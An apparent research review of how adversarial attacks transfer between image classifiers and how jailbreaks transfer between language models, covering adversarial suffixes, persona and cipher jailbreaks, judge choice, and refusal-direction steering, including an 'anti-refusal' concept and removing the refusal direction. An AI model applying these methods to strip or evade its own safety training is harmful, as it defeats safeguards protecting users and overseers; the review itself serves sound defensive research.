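A technique called defensive distillation stopped attacks developed directly on the protected model but not attacks developed on an unprotected substitute. Adversarial training with small changes to the images had the same problem. In one test, direct attacks succeeded 10% of the time and attacks from a substitute 39%. Both defenses hid the information an attacker uses to find a weakness, an effect known as gradient masking, but left the weakness in place. Adversarial training with larger changes held up much better. Direct attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time and transferred attacks of the same size 1.3%. Some early defenses therefore failed because they had never given much protection,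 not because protection is hard to generalize.

Using different kinds of models doesn't fully stop attacks from transferring either. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues compared five kinds of classifier on MNIST. Depending on which kind of classifier the attack came from, neural networks misclassified between 0.8% and 38.3% of the attack images, and decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89%. A majority vote among all five still misclassified up to 44%.

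### How much two models share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap. For each digit, they looked for attack directions at right angles to one another, so that no attack was a variation on another. With two simple networks, they found an average of 44 directions that fooled the first network, of which about 25 also fooled the second. With two convolutional networks, the type then standard for images, they found 15 that fooled the first, of which 2 also fooled the second. The overlap evidently depends a good deal on the architecture.

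They also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries were. An image moved in an adversarial direction reached the source network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. An undefended target's boundary was typically only another 0.32 away, so a change of about 2 would usually cross both, and the attacks were allowed changes of up to 5. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues' smallest changes rarely transferred and slightly larger ones often did. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap to 0.63, which was still too small to stop the attacks.

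Some attacks need no source model. Tramèr and colleagues shifted the pixels of each 3 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 to disguise it as a 7, and did the reverse for 7s. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, an ordinary neural network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The weakness comes from the data, and any model that relies on the difference between the averages will have it.

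Two models can both be easy to fool without being vulnerable to the same attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered two pixels at the center of every digit, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model can't use this difference, because neither pixel is informative without the other, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and tell the digits apart. Before the alteration, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterward, both were still easy to fool, but attacks on one didn't work on the other. The experiment shows that whether attacks transfer depends on which features the models have learned to use. An attacker who knew about both models could still fool them together by combining two changes.

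### Fragile features and the mislabeled images

That idea became a full theory with Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, and they write the correct label y as +1 or −1, for "cat" or "dog", say. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

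Here E means the average over all images. The feature is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose ear shape and a faint fur texture both have a usefulness of 0.5. If an attacker can shift the ear feature by 0.1 and the texture feature by 2, their usefulness falls to 0.4 and −1.5 in the worst case. Ear shape still helps the classifier under attack, but the texture now indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ear shape over texture.

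To show that such fragile features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they took a picture of a dog, changed it imperceptibly until a standard classifier classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They altered and relabeled the whole collection this way, trained a new classifier on it, and tested that classifier on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures.

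When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the new classifier scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing. But it could have learned from faint traces of visible features, such as cat ears, that the imperceptible changes added to the images. So in a second version, the researchers changed the labels by a fixed rule. For example, all dogs were labeled as cats. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would then learn to call dogs cats and score very poorly on the test. The new classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on a simplified version of ImageNet, so the imperceptible changes must have contained real information about cats.

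Transfer follows from this, since models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabeled images made with one source model. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often attacks made with the source model worked on an ordinary model with that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, but Ilyas and colleagues also cite supporting work by Preetum Nakkiran, who deliberately made adversarial examples that did not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn the task from them.

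The theory also offers an explanation for universal perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported in 2017. These are single patterns that each fool a classifier on many images. Ilyas and colleagues interpret such a pattern as a fragile feature, which the classifier treats as evidence for the wrong label in any image the attacker adds it to.

Some papers question parts of this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features are small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than hidden statistical patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as natural ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.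 Ilyas and colleagues also allow for such bugs. There is no obvious reason for these bugs to transfer, so the theory is best read as an explanation of the attacks that do transfer.

### Robustness passed on through data

If attacks transfer because models learn the same fragile features, giving models only robust features to learn might make protection transfer too. The other half of Ilyas and colleagues' paper tests this.

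They began with an adversarially trained classifier. For each training image, say of a frog, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the robust classifier's last-layer representations of the two images matched. They labeled the result "frog". The new image contains the frog features that the robust classifier uses, while everything else in it comes from a random picture and is unrelated to frogs. They then trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. As a control, they repeated the process starting from a standard classifier.

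The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. Attack size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Training | No attack | Attack size 0.25 | Attack size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on data distilled from the standard classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
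| Standard, on data distilled from the robust classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

Training on the data from the robust classifier raised accuracy against the smaller attacks by 44 points over standard training, while adversarial training raised it by 78. Against the larger attacks, the gains were 22 and 71 points. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 search steps, barely lowered the new classifier's accuracy further, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains. The method also worked when the new classifier had a different architecture from the robust one.

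Someone can make this data set once and give it to others, who get some protection without running adversarial training. This defense is much weaker than the original, lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten points, and does nothing for existing models, because a model has to be trained on the data set from the start. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that only failures transfer between models.

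### Smoothing and denoising

Randomized smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of an image, can protect an existing classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far its guarantee reaches when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B that of the runner-up. No change shorter than R can then alter the result, where

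R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, and R is 0.64.

Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. In the proof, the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities has a flat boundary between the copies that get answer A and the rest, and the attacker moves the image straight toward it. The share of copies that get answer A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.32 lowers this share from 90% to 74% at worst, and a change must have a length of at least 0.64 to lower it to 50%.

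The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's architecture or on how the attacker found the change, so the guarantee covers transferred attacks, white-box attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet. Under Ilyas and colleagues' theory, noise might help so many different models because it should obscure fragile features more than robust ones.

The main limitation is that R is small. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over all of them, moves each by less than half of one of the 255 steps in its range. Moving every number by 4/255, which is still hard to see, gives a change of length about 6.1, well outside the guarantee. Rotating the picture or covering part of it with a sticker usually changes it by far more.

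Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because the defender can only estimate p_A by running the classifier many times. Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, 100 runs can certify a radius of at most 1.5σ at 99.9% confidence (0.75 in the example), and 100,000 runs at most 3.8σ (1.9). Increasing σ would raise these limits, but the added noise also makes the image harder to recognize and so tends to lower p_A.

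An ordinary classifier often performs badly on noisy images, which makes its certified radius tiny or zero. Developers can retrain it on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. Adding a denoiser leaves the classifier unchanged, and the proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as a single function. The same denoiser could work with many classifiers, although each combination would have its own radius.

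Denoising without the smoothing vote, which researchers call purification, takes less computation but has no guarantee. A purifier might blur the image, compress it as a JPEG, or add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* put eight purifiers in front of the same standard classifier, and they looked rather good as portable protection. They lowered accuracy by between 2 and 13 points on images that the classifier had got right without them. An attack developed on the classifier alone succeeded every time without a purifier, but only between 5% and 33% of the time with one.

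### Defenses that fail together

The purifiers did much worse against an attacker who allowed for purification. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* developed attacks through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model, and tried them unchanged on the other eight, with a limit of 4/255. The attacks succeeded between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time. The study's reported average of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier; without it, the average is 79.5%. Some of these successes may be errors that the purifiers cause even without an attack, but such errors are far too few to account for the result.

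The study covers two other groups of defenses. One consists of four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, and the other of three adversarially trained vision encoders, each plugged into the same vision-language model. The success rates below are for untargeted attacks with the same limit of 4/255:

| Group | Attack developed on the same system | Attack developed on another system in the group |
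|---|---|---|
| Purifiers | 100% for two blurring filters, not tested on the other six | 58.0% to 96.2%, from the fast diffusion model |
| Adversarially trained classifiers | 14.2% to 42.0% | 1.4% to 13.6% |
| Adversarially trained vision encoders | 12.8% to 13.8% | 6.0% to 11.8% |

The adversarially trained classifiers resisted an average of about 94% of the attacks from one another, so the study's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fits them poorly at this limit. It fits better at 16/255, where an average of 37.2% of attacks succeeded. The vision encoders are more worrying than they appear from their low attack success rates, because attacks developed on one encoder worked on another 11.6% of the time, almost as often as attacks developed directly on that second encoder (12.8%).

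The proposed explanation is that robust training tends to leave different models sensitive to the same parts of an image. An ordinary classifier is sensitive to details scattered all over the image, and these details differ between classifiers. Robust training makes a model ignore most of them and rely on meaningful regions, such as the outline of an animal, which are much the same for every model. To check this, the researchers mapped which pixels each classifier responded to, and in which direction. The maps of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common, while those of robust classifiers overlapped, even across architectures.

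Attacks transfer better from adversarially trained models to ordinary ones than in the other direction. In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, attacks developed on an adversarially trained network fooled an ordinary one 40.9% of the time, while attacks developed on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. This happens because an attack on a robust model has to change features that nearly every model uses, whereas an attack on an ordinary model can rely on details that a robust model ignores. In the 2026 study, a standard attack with a perturbation limit of 16/255 fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time when developed on a robust classifier, compared with 6.2% when developed on an ordinary one.

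Every purifier fed the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it, which weakens the purifier result. The researchers reply that a shared classifier isn't enough for attacks to transfer, since attacks developed through a simple blurring filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time against one of the diffusion purifiers, compared with 63.6% for attacks developed through the fast diffusion model. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often the attacks would succeed if each purifier protected a different classifier, as would be likely in practice.

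The study leaves out detectors, which reject suspicious images instead of trying to classify them correctly. The researchers expect detectors to behave like ordinary classifiers and not to develop the same shared weaknesses, but they did not test this. They also did not test whether attacks transfer between families of defenses, such as from a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier. They found shared failures between defenses that pursue the same goal in similar ways, so a defender who combines different families may or may not face the same problem.

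## Experiments on jailbreak transfer between language models

Language models share some weaknesses with one another, as image classifiers do. This was not obvious in advance, because an attacker can change a pixel by a fraction of a percent but can't change a word that slightly. The number of shared weaknesses that researchers find depends on the kind of jailbreak, how similar the models are and, to a surprising degree, how the researchers decide that a jailbreak has worked.

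### The first transferable suffixes

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated white-box search to find suffixes, short strings of mostly meaningless text appended to a harmful request. They developed the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and then tested them on closed models. The attack worked for about 87% of requests on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. These figures count a request as broken if any suffix in a small set worked, so the success rate for a single suffix was lower.

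Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. If so, the attackers had a source model that already partly imitated the target.

In their reply, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Models trained to refuse only by imitating example answers were easy to break, while those also trained on preferences between answers were very hard to break, even with suffixes developed directly on them. The difference in training can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on preferences, and the earlier suffixes often worked on both. In a talk, Angell (2026) said that attacks of this type no longer work well on most models.

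### Predicting which jailbreaks will transfer

Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict transfer. They applied each of 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tried the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, and all dated from 2024. Each model answered every prompt ten times, which produced about two million answers for the judge to score. As before, a jailbreak's strength is its mean score, and its success is its highest score.

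For nearly one prompt in five, the best and worst of the ten answers differed by the maximum possible amount, so anyone who collected only one answer could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success.

The researchers expected jailbreaks to transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. To measure similarity, they gave both models the same harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, which other prompts had the closest representations. Similarity is then

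(links that both models have) / (links that at least one model has)

Here is an invented example with four prompts, counting only the single nearest neighbor of each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbor in model A | Nearest neighbor in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about cake | Poem about rain | Cake recipe |
| Poem about rain | Poem about cake | Poem about cake |

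Three of the five distinct links appear in both models, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The models differ only in whether they place a poem about cake closer to another poem or to a cake recipe. The measure depends on which prompts are close together, not on their coordinates, so it works for models with representations of different lengths and is unaffected by rotations.

Angell and colleagues used 10,000 prompts and the 100 nearest neighbors of each. They took representations from a layer four-fifths of the way through each model because it predicted transfer best. Choosing the layer this way probably inflates the results a little.

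The measure of transfer is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that strength on the source perfectly separates the jailbreaks that work on the target from those that don't.

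The AUROC measures how well a jailbreak's strength predicts whether it transfers, not how often jailbreaks transfer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 jailbreaks work on the source model, and only the ten strongest of those also work on the target. The AUROC is then a perfect 1, although the transfer rate is 10/300, or about 3%.

The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the researchers averaged the two AUROCs for each pair, which leaves 190 comparisons. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity had a high one. In the talk, Angell called the correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large, which gives just 15 pairs. Three of those six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

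Someone at the talk objected that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet refuse harmful requests only after it. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist, but replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. Both points seem right. Similarity on harmless text can't guarantee that two models refuse alike, but among models that have all had safety training, it seems to help predict which jailbreaks they share.

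### Making one model resemble another

Models from the same family tend to be similar, but they also tend to share training data, so similarity might not be what causes jailbreaks to transfer. To test this, Angell and colleagues made one model more like another and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, training the source model of the attack to imitate the target model's answers.

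The teacher answered only harmless instructions, 52,000 in all, and the student trained on those answers. The researchers also mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals, because fine-tuning on harmless data alone tends to erase a model's safety training. They tested three teacher-student pairs, each from different model families. In the largest pair, Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters taught Qwen-2.5 with 14 billion, and similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the share of neighbors the two models had in common rose from about 44% to about 59%.

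Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This held for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new suffixes developed directly on the student. The gains were small for the smallest models and larger for the biggest pair. The 2026 version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, concludes that jailbreaks transfer because models represent text in similar ways, not because of incidental flaws in their safety training.

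The experiment is better evidence than the correlation, and it fits Zou and colleagues' suggestion about Vicuna and ChatGPT. But the increase has another possible explanation, because the researchers counted only jailbreaks that were strong on the student. If distillation made the student harder to break, only the more powerful jailbreaks would be counted, and these would do better on any target. Testing the same jailbreaks on an unrelated third model would separate the two explanations. The sample is also small, with only three pairs, each trained in one way.

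In one case, distillation made the student model harder to jailbreak. A well-known persona jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse that jailbreak too. Angell suggested that making a student more similar to its teacher can transfer either the teacher's vulnerabilities or its resistance.

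That would be a rather striking case of protection moving between models, since the training data contained no examples of the jailbreak. However, the result comes from one jailbreak and one pair of models, and Angell warned against drawing large conclusions from it. The training data also included the student's own refusals. Without them, distillation destroyed the student's safety training instead of improving it.

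### Personas, ciphers and suffixes

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona-style jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a role or otherwise present the request as acceptable, transfer between models far more often than cipher-style ones, which encode or scramble the request to disguise it. The proposed explanation is that persona-style jailbreaks use ordinary language and so exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model.

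*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, classifies jailbreaks similarly. It groups ciphers with attacks that exploit model-dependent weaknesses, and it attributes the success of attacks that use human manipulation strategies to language models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. Developers want that tendency, so they can't simply train it away.

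A cipher can also fail because the target model can't read it. Angell described a model that misunderstood a scrambled request for malware and gave harmless advice about logging in to another computer. Its confusion was not a useful protection, and a more capable model might decode the request correctly. Ciphers could therefore transfer better between stronger models, unless safety training improves along with the ability to read them.

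Even the very successful persona that Qwen learned to refuse worked extremely well on only about three to six of the 20 models.

Suffixes look like nonsense, so one might expect them to behave like ciphers. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied why some of them work beyond the case they were made for. They took 100 harmful requests and developed 100 suffixes for each on four models, which gave them 10,000 suffixes per model. They then measured how each suffix moved the model's representation along its refusal direction, the direction that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. If r is the refusal direction, the push of a suffix is

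push = (representation of the request) · r − (representation of the request with the suffix) · r

Suffixes that lowered a request's score along the refusal direction by more were more likely to transfer. For example, a suffix that lowers a score from 8 to 3 would be more likely to transfer than one that lowers it from 8 to 7. Requests that scored lower to begin with were easier to break, presumably because their scores didn't have to fall as far. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, which varied between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one also worked on the other.

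Much of this work concerns transfer between requests on the same model. In tests between models, jailbreak suffixes developed on Llama 3.2, which is harder to break than Qwen, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. Attacks on robust image classifiers showed the same pattern. The difference between Llama and Qwen may simply reflect how easy Qwen is to break, since suffixes also transferred most readily between requests on Qwen.

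The results suggest that a meaningless string can transfer between two models because the same text can push both away from refusal, even if their refusal directions are numerically unrelated.

### Two training runs on the same data

If models share weaknesses because they learned from the same data, two models with identical training should fall for the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of one billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data collections, changing only the random seed. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

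They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model did not refuse. The table shows how strongly the prompts' success rates correlated between two models, corrected for chance variation in the answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the same pattern of successes and failures. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and gives their success rate on the other as a share of their success rate on the first.

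| What the two models share | Correlation | Effect kept by the best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 91.9% |

Repeating the pretraining substantially changed which jailbreaks worked, and changing the data as well added only a little to this effect. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated a run with its original seed on their own hardware, the correlation between the two runs was just 0.844. The data did affect how often jailbreaks worked, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

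The strongest prompts kept more than 90% of their effect on a model from a different run with different data (last column), which is the result that matters most to an attacker. A defender needs to know which attacks to prepare for, and that information transfers less well. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the best one for a given model was also the best for a model from another run on the same data only 27% of the time. A developer who retrained a model from scratch and relied on the old test results would often prepare for the wrong attack.

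This is some of the clearest evidence for an asymmetry, because the researchers controlled the training. Still, it compares attacks with knowledge about attacks, not with defenses. The models are also tiny by current standards. All of those in the table had the same architecture and learned to refuse from the same safety examples, which could be why strong prompts transferred so well. The scores also count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Chang and colleagues' judge put the average success rate at 52.8%, but it missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%.

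### How the choice of judge changes the result

A model can respond to a jailbreak without refusing or actually helping, and counting such responses as successes can reverse a study's conclusion. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search to build a collection of jailbreaks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then tried each collection unchanged on the other three. The first version of the study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. The second, from November 2026, also required the answer to be harmful.

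The table gives both measures for three of the generations. Ranges cover collections developed on the other generations.

| Target | Harmful answers, jailbreaks developed on it | Harmful answers, jailbreaks from other generations | Non-refusals, jailbreaks developed on it | Non-refusals, jailbreaks from other generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7% to 7.9% | 59.4% | 49% to 52% |
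| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5% to 6.7% | 68.7% | 44% to 46% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4% to 2.8% | 33.9% | 14% to 18% |

Jailbreaks developed on other Gemma generations were more than 80% as effective at avoiding refusals from Gemma 1 as those developed on Gemma 1 itself. They were about 20% to 40% as effective at getting harmful responses from it. Across all four generations, jailbreaks produced harmful responses 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the model they were developed on, and 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others.

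These are shares of the whole collection, including jailbreaks that never worked on their source model, so they are not strict transfer rates. Still, the strict rate from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 must have been low. About 33.7% of the jailbreaks developed on Gemma 3 worked there, and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4. Even if every jailbreak that worked on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, the transfer rate would be only about 7%.

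Mitra also sent the models 400 plain harmful requests. These drew harmful answers 5.2% of the time from Gemma 1, 11.3% from Gemma 3 and 4.6% from Gemma 4. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, jailbreaks from other generations drew harmful answers less often than the plain requests did. The comparison is rough because the mix of requests differed, but it provides no evidence that the jailbreaks kept any useful effect.

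The kind of jailbreak probably explains part of the apparent contradiction between this result and the studies in which jailbreaks transfer well. Mitra's search sorted jailbreaks by strategy, harm category and six text formats, five of which encode or disguise the request. If it filled these slots evenly, most of the collection was cipher-style, which Angell and colleagues found transfers poorly. The search also fitted each jailbreak to one model, whereas Angell and colleagues used well-known strategies. Strategies that work on several models are more likely to become well known, so choosing well-known ones favors jailbreaks that transfer.

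Mitra's harm scores have problems too. The main judge was a model with 8 billion parameters. When a larger judge checked 52 answers, the two agreed about refusal 96% of the time, but the larger one confirmed only 34 of the 46 answers that the smaller one had labeled harmful. Refusal is easier to recognize than harm, which helps explain why so many researchers measure it. The differences between generations are also uncertain, because there were only three runs of the search per model, but the gap between the two ways of scoring is much too large to be noise.

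The judge affects measurements of defenses as well. Suppose that researchers try 100 jailbreaks developed on a source model, and a defense tuned on that same model, with these invented results:

| | Source, no defense | Source, with defense | Target, no defense | Target, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are not refusals | 80 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| Answers that are harmful | 60 | 15 | 12 | 3 |

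If the judge counts every response that isn't a refusal as a success, the jailbreaks keep 88% of their effect on the target model. The defense removes 75% of successes on the source model but only 14% on the target, so the attacks appear to transfer and the defense doesn't. If the judge counts only harmful responses, the jailbreaks keep 20% of their effect, and the defense removes 75% of successes on both models. The results could differ this way if the defense made the target give vague, useless answers instead of refusing.

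Harm is the better measure for most purposes, but it also depends on the target model's ability. A weak model may comply fully and still give useless instructions, so a low rate of harmful answers can reflect poor ability rather than good protection. Mitra recommends reporting both the compliance rate and the rate of harmful answers, which at least makes the difference visible.

The number of answers collected per jailbreak also affects the rates. Mitra collected one, with the models' randomness turned off, while Angell and colleagues took the best of ten, so their rates would differ even with the same jailbreaks, models and judge.

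### One mechanism or several

Developers train many defenses on known jailbreaks. Whether these defenses also stop new kinds depends partly on whether different jailbreaks work the same way inside the model.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found signs that different classes of jailbreak work through a shared mechanism. The researchers compared a model's representations with and without one class of jailbreak and extracted a "jailbreak vector", a direction associated with that class. Steering the model with this vector also made other classes less effective, including ones with very different wording. Effective jailbreaks noticeably weakened the model's internal signal that a prompt was harmful, which might be the shared mechanism. The suffix study is consistent with this, since the suffixes that transferred were mostly those that pushed the model strongly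 away from refusal.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's representations as input, to predict whether each attempt would succeed. On methods included in their training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

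The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt.

Neither result settles whether different jailbreaks work through the same mechanism. A vector that makes a model more sensitive to harm could weaken every jailbreak even if each one worked differently, just as a stricter safety instruction might. A probe can also fail on a new method that works through the same mechanism as the methods it was trained on. If prompts in a certain format usually succeed in the training data, the probe may learn to detect the format instead of whatever makes the model comply. That would also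 explain accuracy below 50%, since a format associated with success in training could be associated with failure in the held-out method.

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models, which reduced harmful answers to plain harmful requests about as much as ordinary safety fine-tuning did. The probes therefore detected features that affect a model's behavior, even though they couldn't reliably predict whether unfamiliar jailbreaks would work. Angell suspects that personas and suffixes work through different mechanisms that may still be connected in the model's overall representation of the text.

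If all jailbreaks have to weaken the same harm signal, a defense that restores the signal could stop new attacks. If they work through separate mechanisms, training on known attacks will leave gaps, and developers will have to add examples of each new kind. Both could be partly true, with many different prompts weakening one signal in different ways. A defense that acted on the signal would then generalize to new jailbreaks, but a detector trained on the known ways of weakening it would not.

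## Experiments on steering and refusal inside models

A defense that acts on a model's internal signal of harm has to find that signal first, and each model stores it in its own coordinates. A direction copied from one model into an unrelated one usually does almost nothing, as the argument about rotated networks implies. But experiments from 2026 suggest that the second model often has an equivalent direction, and that researchers can often translate the first into it.

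### Finding a direction and using it

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The total after a given layer is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which researchers usually treat as the model's representation at that point. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these lists.

The simplest way to find such a direction is a difference of means. Researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record its representation at the end of each, and subtract one average from the other:

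direction = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

In an invented example with two numbers per representation, the harmful average is (5, 4) and the harmless average is (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which scaled to a length of 1 gives r = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with the representation (4, 3) scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 along r. The harmful average scores 6.2 and the harmless average 1.2, so a detector with its threshold halfway between them, at 3.7, flags the request. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of r to the representation while the model runs. Adding 5r changes the representation to (7, 7) and raises the score to 9.8.

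*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) credits Arditi and colleagues (2024) with showing how strongly one such direction can control refusal. Adding it makes a chat model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Removing the direction tests whether it causes refusal, because if it merely accompanied refusal, the model would go on refusing without it.

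The same direction can strengthen a model's defenses. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction for each of nine safety-trained models, using 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then altered each model's weights so that its layers always add a small push toward refusal. The share of harmful requests refused rose from 81.3% to 99.5% for Yi-6B, and from 79.5% to 92.7% for Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Compliance with harmless requests changed by less than two percentage points on seven of the nine models, but fell from 98.6% to 91.4% on the smallest.

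The protection against jailbreaks varied widely between models. On one collection, the attack success rate fell from 14.8% to 1.8% on Llama-3.1 8B, but only from 81.2% to 43.9% on Qwen2.5 14B. The recipe helped every model that had room to improve, but did not make them equally safe. The jailbreaks came from fixed benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the recipe would resist adaptive attacks.

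### One method for hundreds of concepts

Beaglehole and colleagues published their general steering method in *Science* in February 2026. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* illustrates it with the concept of a conspiracy theorist. The researchers collect a model's representations of 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things. They train an algorithm called a recursive feature machine to find the patterns that distinguish the two sets. Strengthening those patterns while the model runs makes it answer like a conspiracy theorist.

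The researchers tested steering with 512 concepts in five classes: fears, kinds of expert, moods, favorite places and personas. They used several large open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek. Strengthening one of the concepts, "anti-refusal", made a model answer requests it would normally decline.

Only the procedure carries over to a new model, so the researchers have to find the directions again for each one. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples. A developer who can rebuild a defense this easily has little need to copy one from another model.

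Beaglehole and colleagues also used the representations for monitoring. Their classifiers used a model's internal activations to detect hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and toxic content, and were more accurate than models that judged the written text. Developers can therefore use the same representations to detect a problem as well as to cause or suppress it.

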